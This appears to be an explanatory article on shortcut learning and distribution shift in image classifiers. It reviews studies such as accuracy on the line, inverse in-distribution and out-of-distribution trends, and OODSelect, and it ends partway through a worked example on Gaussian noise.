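# Why deep networks often generalise well to new data yet fail under harmless changes such as rotation and noise

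## The two observations and the terms needed to compare them

A deep neural network is a program built from many layers of simple arithmetic. It has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the program's outputs match a large set of examples. An image classifier, for example, takes in the pixels of a photograph and outputs a label such as "cow" or "teapot". People who test image classifiers keep making two observations that seem to conflict.

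Image classifiers cope fairly well with photographs from a new source. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) gathered 10,000 new photographs by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories of object, and ran existing classifiers on them. The best ones still labelled about 72 percent of the new photographs correctly. Yet such classifiers can fail on a photograph they have already labelled correctly if it is tilted or made slightly grainy. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out that such a change can completely ruin a network's prediction, even though a human would still see the same category. This is surprising because the tilted photograph is almost the same as the original, whereas a new one shows an object and a scene that the network has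 never seen.

Much of the conflict between the two observations goes away if one asks how much a network relies on features that happened to be useful in training, and how much a given change alters those features. Asking these questions precisely requires some terminology.

### Distributions and accuracies

The training distribution is the probability distribution over pairs of pictures and labels from which the training examples are drawn. A distribution shift is any difference between it and the distribution of the data on which people later use the model. Some shifts are natural, meaning that they come from collecting data in another place, at another time or by another procedure. Others are corruptions, which come from degrading existing pictures with noise, blur or compression.

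*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) uses $D$ for the training distribution and $D'$ for a different one. In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples from $D$ that the model did not see in training, and out-of-distribution accuracy is the share on examples from $D'$. High accuracy on $D$ does not by itself guarantee anything about accuracy on $D'$, since two classifiers can agree on nearly every picture from $D$ for quite different reasons.

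### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives the standard illustration of those different reasons. It showed that a commercial image-tagging service recognised a cow in an Alpine pasture with near certainty but missed cows on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) added camels and turned the case into a thought experiment. Suppose most training pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert. A network can then classify nearly all of these pictures correctly by sorting green landscapes from beige ones, but it will fail on an easy picture of a cow on sand.

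In this example the animal's shape is a core feature, meaning that it determines the label in every setting where the task is posed. The background is a shortcut feature (many papers call this a "spurious feature") because it predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A nuisance feature carries no information about the label, though a trained network may still respond to it. Beery and colleagues list several for wildlife cameras, including poor lighting, motion blur and an animal half hidden by a bush.

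*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on software that picks the best algorithm for a problem, has a compact formal version. Its definition splits the input into $z_{\text{core}}$ and $z_{\text{spurious}}$, with $y$ for the quantity to predict, and requires that

- in training, $z_{\text{spurious}}$ and $y$ are dependent given $z_{\text{core}}$;
- in use, $z_{\text{spurious}}$ and $y$ are independent given $z_{\text{core}}$.

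In words, the background adds information about the label in training beyond what the animal's shape provides, and later it adds none. This definition is stricter than ordinary usage. If the shape determined the label in every training picture, grass would add nothing and would not meet the definition, although a network could still use it. The looser sense, predictive in training and unreliable elsewhere, covers that case too.

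Whether a property is a shortcut or a nuisance depends on the data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays partly from a metal token that hospital staff place in the picture. The token has nothing to do with lungs, but both the tokens and the rate of pneumonia differed between hospitals, so the token helped predict the diagnosis. Similarly, if every camel picture came from one cheap camera, grain would predict "camel".

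A feature's reliability also has nothing to do with the size of its signal. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) includes a toy numerical version of the cow problem in which the background signal is a hundred times as large as the animal signal. The background can be the larger signal in real pictures too, since grass may fill most of the frame.

### Where the name comes from, and what people dispute

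The term "shortcut learning" in its present sense comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who used it for problems that researchers had studied separately under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more challenging conditions. Their toy example is a set of images of stars and moons, in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Shape separates the two classes, but so does location, and so does the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller. Since all three rules work on images of this kind, finding out which one a network has learned requires different images, such as ones with the stars moved to other corners.

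They write that networks do not suffer from a general lack of out-of-distribution generalisation, a remark that is easy to misread. Their evidence is that networks confidently label abstract patterns as "guitar" when a person may see no guitar in them. This is generalisation that nobody intended, and it has no bearing on accuracy on new photographs.

Researchers disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics the word means non-causal. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 machine learning papers and found only 12 that used a causal definition. In the survey, 126 papers called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise, 104 because it is irrelevant to the task, 80 because it does harm and 53 because a human would not use it (some papers gave several reasons). A correlation can meet one of these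 criteria but not another. For example, an elephant's skin texture is surely relevant to identifying it, but a classifier that relies on texture and ignores shape does not recognise elephants the way people do.

Defining shortcuts by their unreliability elsewhere matches the view of the largest group, and of Arjovsky and colleagues, who call a correlation spurious when nobody expects it to hold in the future as it did in the past. The weakness of this definition is that, as Bell and Wang note, no correlation holds in every conceivable distribution, so we always need to specify what "elsewhere" means. For example, grass is a good clue that an image contains a cow if the camera will only ever watch one dairy farm.

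### What "harmless" means

A harmless change is one that leaves the correct answer plain to a person. This human judgement doesn't measure how much the change alters the features a network uses, and a change that looks mild can alter them greatly. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, on 133 kinds and strengths of image change. On one set of questions, strong darkening, which looks drastic, lowered the scores of nine models by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while mild glass blur, which slightly scrambles the image as textured glass does, lowered them by 8.1.

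Whether an unusual pose is harmless to people also depends on how long they can look. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people correctly named 98.9 percent of objects in unusual poses with unlimited viewing time. When they saw each object for only 40 milliseconds, they correctly named 69.8 percent of those in unusual poses and 90.2 percent of those that were upright.

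Rotation needs particular care because it sometimes changes the right answer. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) considers handwritten digits under a half-turn. A 0 or an 8 keeps its label. A 6 becomes a 9, so a network that gave the same answer before and after a half-turn would have to get some of these digits wrong. An upside-down 4 does not become another digit, but it has probability zero under the training distribution. This last case is the puzzling one, because a person easily recognises an upside-down 4, while the network's training gave it no information about how to classify one.

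Rotation is less clearly harmless for questions about spatial relations. Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found in *When Relations Break* that a quarter-turn lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such questions. They scored the models against the answers for the upright picture, and argue that people mentally turn the picture back. That may be true, but a cup to the left of a plate is above it on the page after a clockwise quarter-turn, so some of the measured loss may come from questions whose answer really had changed.

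### Three things a change can do to a shortcut

A change in the data can reverse the link between a shortcut and the label, so that cows now stand on sand and camels on grass. It can erase the link, either by placing both animals on either background at random or by removing the background. It can also move the shortcut outside the range seen in training, as when a cow stands on a bright blue studio floor.

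Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, offers a calculation that shows how much depends on which of these happens. The model has two labels and two clues, each of which points to one label or the other. The core clue agrees with the true label with probability $(1+\gamma)/2$ everywhere. The shortcut agrees with probability $(1+\rho)/2$, and $\rho$ varies from one data source to the next. Take Li's values, $\gamma = 0.55$ and a training $\rho$ of 0.80, and read the clues as animal and background. The animal, as well as the network can make it out, gives the right answer 77.5 percent of the time, and the background 90 percent. A classifier that minimises its training error will go by the background. Its later accuracy is then simply $(1+\rho_{\text{test}})/2$:

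| Link between background and label in the new data | $\rho_{\text{test}}$ | Accuracy going by background | Accuracy going by animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly weaker than in training | 0.70 | 85% | 77.5% |
| Erased | 0 | 50% | 77.5% |
| Partly reversed | −0.30 | 35% | 77.5% |

The classifier is the same in every row. In the top row, it is more accurate than the classifier that uses the animal. A network tested on new photographs in which cows still mostly stand on grass is in roughly the same position. A network can therefore rely heavily on a shortcut and still be accurate on data from a new source.

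Li's clues take only two values, so the model has no room for the blue floor. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, do cover it. Let $z$ be the value of a feature that does not determine the label, with density $p$ in training and $q$ in use. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of values that occur on one side only and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of values that occur on both. They define

$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y} |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz .$$

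Diversity shift (left) measures how much of the data has values found on only one side. A blue floor adds to it. Correlation shift (right) measures how much each label's probability changes between the two sides at values they share, giving little weight to rare values. It increases when the correlation between grass and cows is removed or reversed. Both measures lie between 0 and 1.

Correlation shift can be hard to see. Ye and colleagues estimated a non-trivial amount of it between ImageNet and the replacement photographs that Recht and colleagues collected, even though the two sets look virtually the same to a person.

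Noise and rotation affect images of cows and camels alike, so they are unlikely to systematically reverse a link between a feature and a label. More plausibly, they remove fine detail that the network was using or produce feature values that never occurred in training. In the second case, the network still returns an answer, but no training example determined what that answer should be.

### Ranking models and measuring a drop

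Part of the puzzle comes from using two different measures. When researchers report that networks generalise well to new data, they often mean that the models that did better on the original test data also do better on the new data. Failure under noise or rotation usually means that a given model's accuracy falls by many percentage points.

Recht and colleagues found that the order of the ImageNet models by accuracy hardly changed when they were tested on a replacement set of new photographs. Miller and colleagues later found a similar regularity, called accuracy on the line, across many other shifts. By that standard the networks generalise very well. But every ImageNet model lost accuracy on the new photographs, typically 11 to 14 percentage points. One of the strongest fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5 to 44.0. Those losses are larger than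 the 8.1 points that the vision-language models lost under mild glass blur, which Saxena and colleagues present as a sign of fragility. The models and tasks differ, so the figures do not show that new photographs are the harder test, but "generalises well" and "fails" can evidently describe losses of similar size.

A corruption may also sharply reduce every model's accuracy without changing their order, so that the ranking looks robust even though the models do not. Some corruptions change the order as well. Miller and colleagues name Gaussian noise, random grain added independently to each pixel, as the most notable exception to their pattern. A fair comparison of new photographs with tilted or grainy ones needs to include both the drop in accuracy and the change in ranking for each.

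## How closely accuracy on new data follows accuracy on familiar data

For many natural shifts, a network's accuracy on new data is easy to predict from its accuracy on familiar data. Miller and colleagues showed this in 2021 with more than 3,000 trained models and about 100,000 test runs. The result might seem surprising if networks rely on shortcuts, since two networks with the same score on familiar pictures could depend on quite different features. Most of the debate since 2021 has been about when this pattern fails and what it obscures.

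### A straight line on a stretched scale

The experiment has three steps, which Miller and colleagues repeated for each pair of distributions $D$ and $D'$:

1. Train many models on data from $D$, varying the type of model, its settings, the length of training and the amount of data.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on fresh data from $D$ and on data from $D'$.
3. Plot each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and out-of-distribution accuracy on the vertical one.

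They also stretched both axes. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so a plot of raw accuracies tends to bend near the ceiling. The probit scale replaces an accuracy $p$ with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve lying to the left of $z$. An accuracy of 50 percent becomes 0, 84.1 percent becomes 1 and 97.7 percent becomes 2, so going from 84.1 to 97.7 percent counts as much as going from 50 to 84.1. Accuracy on the line means that some slope $m$ and intercept $c$ satisfy

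$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)) \approx m\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D}(f)) + c$$

for all the models $f$ at once.

Of the two ImageNet models from the previous section, AlexNet fell from 56.5 percent on the original test to 44.0 percent on the replacement photographs, or from 0.16 to −0.15 on the probit scale. The stronger model fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, or from 0.95 to 0.59. A straight line through these two points on the probit scale predicts that a model with 70 percent on the original test will get about 57.5 percent on the replacement photographs.

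Predictions of this kind are very accurate. The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for. An $R^2$ of 1 means that every model lies exactly on the line. Miller and colleagues found an $R^2$ of 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on the replacement photographs (known as ImageNet-V2). They found an $R^2$ of 0.995 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and tested on a re-collected version called CIFAR-10.1.

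These shifts are small, but the line also held for some larger ones. In a satellite image classification task, the training images dated from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. A model's score was its accuracy in the region of the world where it did worst, and the fit was still 0.984. The fit was looser for wildlife photographs from cameras in new places, at 0.881 for networks first trained on ImageNet and only 0.536 for networks trained from scratch. Among image corruptions, synthetic fog gave a fit of 0.990, but the results for Gaussian noise did not follow the line.

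Changing a model's settings, stopping its training early or giving it as little as 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training pictures changed its accuracy but left it on the line. Older methods also lay on the line, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training picture. So, on these shifts, deep networks do better than older methods on new data because they do better on familiar data, and by about as much as the line predicts.

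The fitted line also lies below the line of equal accuracy, so models lose accuracy on new data even where the fit is nearly perfect. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), a DenseNet, a common kind of image network, scored 95.5 percent on the original test set and 87.6 percent on the re-collected one. Miller and colleagues note that people, by contrast, do about equally well on both sets.

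A high $R^2$ is partly due to the wide range of accuracies among the models plotted. If accuracies run from 30 to 95 percent, a line can account for nearly all the variation and still rank the best few models in the wrong order. An $R^2$ of 0.995 is therefore less useful for choosing between two models at 94 and 95 percent than it appears.

### Tissue slides and other places where the line fails

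The clearest exception that Miller and colleagues found among natural shifts is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, which stain and scan their slides differently. The task is to tell whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour. Among models that were about 95 percent accurate on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent.

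Luck in training does not explain all of the spread, which remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each type of model over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not tighten the relationship. Strong data augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the images, narrowed the spread considerably but did not remove it. Such a spread would be expected if several features, some of them tied to one hospital's stain or scanner, can each support 95 percent accuracy at the training hospitals, but the result does not identify those features. Miller and colleagues also suspected that slides from one hospital are so alike that a large test set contains few independent examples. When they imitated this with near-copies of CIFAR-10 pictures, out-of-distribution accuracy did become more variable.

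To see how common such exceptions are, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, assembled 172 pairs of a training set and a shifted test set from 36 datasets. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks, which means that they took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on each new task. Their plots took four typical shapes:

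- a rising line, for example when networks trained on clip art had to classify sketches;
- a vertical line, when networks trained on sketches had to classify photographs, with nearly equal scores on sketches and widely different ones on photographs;
- a horizontal line near zero, when networks went from infographics to quick doodles and nothing they had learned carried over;
- a shapeless cloud, when they went from one wildlife camera to another.

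Wenzel and colleagues found that the ranking of architectures on new data looked largely random from one pair of datasets to the next. They argue that if a vertical line only meant that the familiar test was too easy to separate good networks from bad ones, the same architectures should come out on top on every new dataset.

The rising line appeared in only some of the pairs tested, so it is not the general rule that earlier work had suggested. Even so, in-distribution error predicted out-of-distribution error better than any other measure taken from a single dataset, including calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and accuracy under synthetic corruptions. Accuracy on another shifted dataset predicted it even better. In a statistical analysis across networks, accuracy on corrupted images varied together with in-distribution accuracy, while accuracy under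 natural shifts varied partly independently. A network's score on noisy or blurred test images is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on data from a new source.

None of their plots showed networks tending to do worse on new (out-of-distribution) data as they did better on familiar (in-distribution) data. They concluded that raising accuracy on familiar data remains a good way to raise accuracy on new data.

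### How the choice of models can hide a falling line

When a strong shortcut's link to the label reverses, accuracy on new data should fall as accuracy on familiar data rises. For example, if cows stood on grass in the old pictures but stand on sand in the new ones, networks that rely more on grass will do better on the old pictures and worse on the new ones. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argued in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that such cases occur and that earlier studies had missed them because of how they sampled models.

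In an experiment on tissue slides, researchers took ten networks trained from different random starting points and froze all but the last layer of each. They retrained that layer for between one and ten passes through the data, using ten random seeds for each number of passes, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly all of the ten networks, more passes slightly raised accuracy on familiar slides but lowered it on slides from a new hospital.

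The differences on familiar slides were small, so the researchers also trained groups of 24 last layers together, with a penalty that pushed the layers in each group to rely on different features. The resulting models covered a much wider range. In some plots, accuracy at the new hospital rose with accuracy on familiar slides up to a point, then fell.

They then took the original 1,000 models, kept only those with ten passes, and plotted all ten networks together. The falling trends disappeared, leaving the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. The ten networks differ so much at the new hospital that pooling them hides the trend within each one, and fixing the number of passes removes the variation that produced the trend. Researchers who keep only the version of each model that scores best on familiar data have the same problem, because they discard the models that would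 reveal a trade-off.

The importance of this result depends on whether such models matter in practice. The diversity penalty produces unusual models, and on the tissue slides only the last layer varied. But Teney and colleagues also tested five other datasets using common training methods without the penalty, and found inverse patterns of varying strength in four. One of the four was Waterbirds, whose makers pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds to make the background a shortcut, so an inverse pattern there is unsurprising. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how often the pattern occurs in data that is collected rather than constructed.

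### Searching for the examples on which better models do worse

Averaging over different kinds of example can also hide a falling trend. In a hypothetical case, as models improve on familiar data, their accuracy on 70 percent of the new pictures falls from 80 to 76 percent, while on the other 30 percent it rises from 50 to 80 percent. Overall accuracy on the new pictures then rises from 71 to about 77 percent, so the plot slopes upward.

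In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) built a set of real pictures on which networks do worse as their CIFAR-10 accuracy rises. They started from CINIC-10, a large set with the same ten categories as CIFAR-10, and removed pictures that a strong model got wrong, since these might be ambiguous or mislabelled. From the rest, they picked the 100 pictures in each category on which accuracy fell most clearly as networks improved overall. On these 1,000 pictures, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points as CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 60 to 80 percent. They chose the pictures using one architecture, and a different one showed the same decline. CINIC-10 as a whole is one of the test sets on which Miller and colleagues found an almost perfect line, with an $R^2$ of 0.991. Accuracy on a whole test set can therefore follow a near-perfect line even when accuracy on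 a small part of it falls sharply as networks improve.

The most recent challenge concerns the size of such parts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a search procedure called OODSelect. It works as follows:

1. Train a large and varied set of models on the familiar data, from 710 to 4,200 depending on the task, and record each model's in-distribution accuracy on the probit scale.
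2. Run every model on every new example and fill in a table with a 1 where the model is right and a 0 where it is wrong.
3. Choose a subset size $S$, and give each example a weight between 0 and 1 that says how far it belongs to the subset.
4. Adjust the weights in small steps to minimise

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}\big) + \lambda\,\big(S-\lVert s\rVert_1\big)^2 .$$

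5. Compute the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

Here $s$ is the list of weights, $\lVert s\rVert_1$ is their sum, and $\mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}$ is a model's accuracy on the weighted examples. The first term makes the correlation between the two accuracies as negative as possible. The second keeps the subset near the chosen size.

Salaudeen and colleagues treat correlations between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak, and report the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The table lists these subsets, with the ordinary (Pearson) correlation for each subset and for the full set of new examples. The last column gives the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

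| New data | Subset | Share of all new examples | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 55,000 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments about other groups of people | 25,000 | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 60,000 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Objects from another photo collection | 800 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
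| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 35,000 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife at a new camera | 1,500 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects | 250 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The most striking result is a correlation of −0.99 on a subset of 30,000 X-rays, 42 percent of the total. The negative results for the sketches and for hospital 5 are much weaker than they first appear, because their rank correlations are positive. A few extreme models probably produce the negative figures. Salaudeen and colleagues write that using rank correlation does not change their conclusions, but it reverses the sign for these two subsets.

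The tissue slides also show how much a correlation depends on which models are included. Miller and colleagues found no linear trend there, yet the 944 models in this study have a correlation of 0.99 at hospital 4 across all examples. The most likely reason is that the 944 include many weak models, which do badly on both familiar and new data and so raise the correlation by widening the range of accuracies.

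### Would such a search always succeed?

A search through 71,433 X-rays for ones that weaker models get right and stronger models get wrong will find plenty, if only by luck. The main safeguard is to test the result on models that weren't used in the search. Salaudeen and colleagues ran the search on 60 percent of the models, used 20 percent to tune it and computed the final correlations on the held-out 20 percent. If better models were, on average, at least as accurate as weaker ones on every X-ray, any group of X-rays would show a flat or rising trend among the held-out models. The trend fell, which means that some X-rays really are harder for the better models.

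The new models might still closely resemble the ones used in the search, as two sizes of the same architecture would. To check this, Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the analysis with each architecture family kept entirely among the search models or entirely among the new ones. The correlations weakened, but the conclusions did not change. The researchers show this for the chest X-rays.

Other controls test whether the search merely collects difficult examples. Random subsets kept the positive correlation of the full data. Small subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples mostly gave correlations near zero, but this is limited evidence, because the correlation is bound to be near zero if every model gets all of those examples wrong. Larger subsets allow a better comparison. Among 20,000 X-rays, the hardest gave a correlation of −0.07, while those the search selected gave −0.97.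 Choosing the pictures that looked least like the training data, as judged by another network, often gave positive correlations and never reproduced the reversals.

Healthy X-rays made up 39 percent of the selected subset and 38 percent of the full set. This rules out the simple form of another explanation for the falling trend, that better models just label more X-rays "no finding". In a task with two answers, a search could then produce a falling trend by selecting patients who do have a finding.

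The reversals are real, at least in the stronger cases, but it is less clear that shortcuts cause them. Kaplun and colleagues found that ordinary in-distribution test sets, where no shift has occurred, also contain many pictures on which better networks do worse. One, labelled "Dalmatian", also shows a football. Only the more accurate networks detect the ball, which makes them less likely to give the expected label. Wrong labels can produce the same effect. Running the same search on in-distribution test data and comparing the sizes of the largest subsets could show how much of a subset is due to the shift, but none of the controls above does this. The controls also hold out models but not examples, so they do not show that anyone could recognise in advance which new patients belong to the affected group. Salaudeen and colleagues did find that certain conditions of the lining of the lungs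 were more common in the X-ray subset, though most of their datasets lack the records for such a check.

Some evidence supports the shortcut explanation. Vision-language models that had not trained specifically on these tasks showed positive correlations on the selected subsets, from 0.62 to 1.00. Similarly, Kaplun and colleagues found that networks with broader pretraining improved on the 1,000 pictures on which other networks got worse. If bad labels were the only cause, better models of every kind should do worse. The reversal seems to depend on what a model learned from its training set. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that their result does not prove that vision-language models resist shortcuts, since both sets of pictures may be equally new, or equally familiar, to these models.

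The claims about OODSelect vary in strength. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the positive correlation "is often" an artefact of averaging, but "can be" in the published abstract. In an MIT News article by Jarvis (2026), *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best average model could be the worst for 6 to 75 percent of the new data. The correlations do not establish this for subsets of that size. With a correlation of −0.46 across models, the best average model could still rank near the middle on the subset. A correlation also does not measure how much accuracy is lost, and in the invented example above, the models lost only four points on the larger group. The safer conclusion is that a rising line describes an average, and that for X-rays and online comments this average includes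 large groups of examples with the opposite trend.

### Forecasting accuracy without labels

A hospital that wants to use a model usually has plenty of its own images but no labels for them, so it cannot measure accuracy directly. Researchers have therefore developed ways to forecast accuracy from a model's behaviour on unlabelled data. Some use the model's confidence. A method called Agreement uses the rate at which two models give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. Where accuracy on new data is linearly related to accuracy on familiar data, the agreement rates on the two kinds of data are often linearly related too.

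Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. They scored each method by the rank correlation between its forecasts and the models' real accuracies, and called a method effective on a dataset if this exceeded 0.7. Some of their results were:

| New data | Effective methods out of ten | Rank correlation for Agreement |
|---|---|---|
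| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 9 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Satellite images from later years | 4 | 0.86 |
| Wildlife at new cameras | 0 | 0.51 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 2 | −0.64 |
| Hair colour, blond men only | 0 | 0.16 |
| Chest X-rays, women who are ill only | 1 | −0.53 |

Agreement predicts how models rank in accuracy almost perfectly on ImageNet-V2, where Miller and colleagues found a near-perfect linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and new data. On the tissue slides, where they found no such relationship, the predicted ranking is reversed. A user without labels cannot tell from the prediction alone which case applies.

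The last two rows come from tests on the subgroup where models usually do worst. In the hair-colour data, blond hair is correlated with being a woman, so models learn to use sex as a shortcut and confidently label blond men as not blond. A method that estimates accuracy from confidence will therefore predict high accuracy where the models fail. To check whether the methods failed because the groups were small, Yu and colleagues ran five of them on single categories from a collection of objects in different artistic styles, where no strong shortcut defined the groups. The failures did not recur, which suggests that the shortcut caused them.

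Corruptions were among the easiest shifts to forecast, even though they can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. The test covers only how the models rank, not how much accuracy they lose. One method became less reliable as the corruptions grew more severe.

### Newer models

Studies of the large vision-language models now in use have measured how far accuracy drops on unfamiliar data, but hardly any have tested for a linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 86.7 percent on familiar-looking pictures, 74.9 percent on an easier set of unfamiliar ones and 58.9 percent on a harder set. Google's Gemini scored about 77 percent on the easier unfamiliar set and 57 percent on the harder one.

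Fitting a line that relates commercial models' accuracy on new data to their accuracy on familiar data would require a test set that is clearly in-distribution for all of them. Miller and colleagues could hold the training data fixed and vary everything else, but commercial models are trained on different collections that their developers mostly keep private. A picture that is new to one model may therefore have been in another's training data.

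## Why accuracy usually carries over

The straight line and the usually moderate loss of accuracy need separate explanations. Miller and colleagues have a theory of the line. Three other explanations concern the size of the loss: shortcuts often keep working in new places, a network that uses many shortcuts can still work when a few of them fail, and models may handle shifts in simple features better than shifts in complex ones.

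### A shift that only rescales the data

In the theory of Miller and colleagues, an example is a list of numbers $x$ with a label $y$, either +1 or −1. Examples labelled +1 form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud around an average $\mu$, and examples labelled −1 form an identical cloud around $-\mu$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how far the clouds spread in each direction. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers in $x$ by weights $w$, adds up the results, and outputs +1 if the total $w\cdot x$ is positive.

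Over all examples labelled +1, this total has average $w\cdot\mu$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$. The classifier is right whenever the total is above zero, which happens with probability $\Phi(w\cdot\mu/\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w})$. By symmetry the same holds for the other label, so on the probit scale

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D(w)) = \frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}} .$$

The top of the fraction is the classifier's signal and the bottom is its spread. Now suppose that the new data have average $\alpha\mu$ and covariance $\gamma^2\Sigma$. The signal changes by a factor of $\alpha$ and the spread by a factor of $\gamma$, so

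$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(w)) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D}(w)) .$$

Since $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ depend only on the data, every linear classifier lies on the same line, whichever features it uses. This helps explain the measured lines, because models that have learned different features can still lose accuracy in the same pattern.

Real shifts probably also push the averages sideways. Miller and colleagues allow for this in the case where the clouds are round, with the same standard deviation $\sigma_0$ in every direction. They add $\beta\Delta$ to the average, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ a classifier's distance from the line is at most

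$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma_0}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of input features. Two random directions in a space with very many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a random push almost entirely misses the one direction that matters to a given classifier. For the values in their simulation, which has 100,000 features, the bound is about 0.14 on the probit scale at 95 percent confidence. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and other non-linear methods followed the same line in the simulation, although the proof does not cover them.

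The theory predicts that a model with 50 percent accuracy on familiar data will also have 50 percent on new data, but a line through the two ImageNet models of the previous section puts such a model at about 38 percent on new data. This mismatch does not refute the theory, which assumes two classes where ImageNet has a thousand, but it does mean that the formula describes the shape of the real pattern better than its position.

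An older model from Recht and colleagues, which Miller and colleagues discuss, does allow for the offset. It gives each image a hardness and each network a skill. Suppose a network of skill $s$ classifies an image of hardness $h$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s-h)$, and hardness follows a bell curve with average $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The network's accuracy is $\Phi\big((s-m)/\sqrt{1+\tau^2}\big)$. Probit accuracy rises in a straight line with skill on every test set, so the probit accuracies on any two test sets lie on a line, and harder photographs lower that line. But the model doesn't identify what makes an image hard, and it can't account for pictures on which better networks do worse.

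### Why added noise breaks the line

Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, added independently to each input number, does not rescale $\Sigma$. It adds the same amount of spread in every direction, including directions in which the data hardly varied before. Probit accuracy becomes

$$\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w+\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2}},$$

where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of the weight vector. Two classifiers with the same signal and spread on clean data can differ in $\lVert w\rVert$, and noise then separates them.

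Two classifiers with signal 2 and spread 1 both have a clean accuracy of $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7 percent. If the first has $\lVert w\rVert=1$, adding noise with $\sigma=0.5$ increases its spread to $\sqrt{1+0.25}\approx1.12$, and its accuracy falls to 96.3 percent. If the second has $\lVert w\rVert=5$, the same noise increases its spread to $\sqrt{1+0.25\times25}\approx2.69$, and its accuracy falls to 77.1 percent.

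Doubling all of a classifier's weights changes none of its answers, so a large $\lVert w\rVert$ matters only relative to the spread. It is a sign that the classifier is amplifying something faint. In the example, there could be two independent features:

- a broad feature, with class averages of ±2 and a standard deviation of 1;
- a faint feature, with class averages of ±0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

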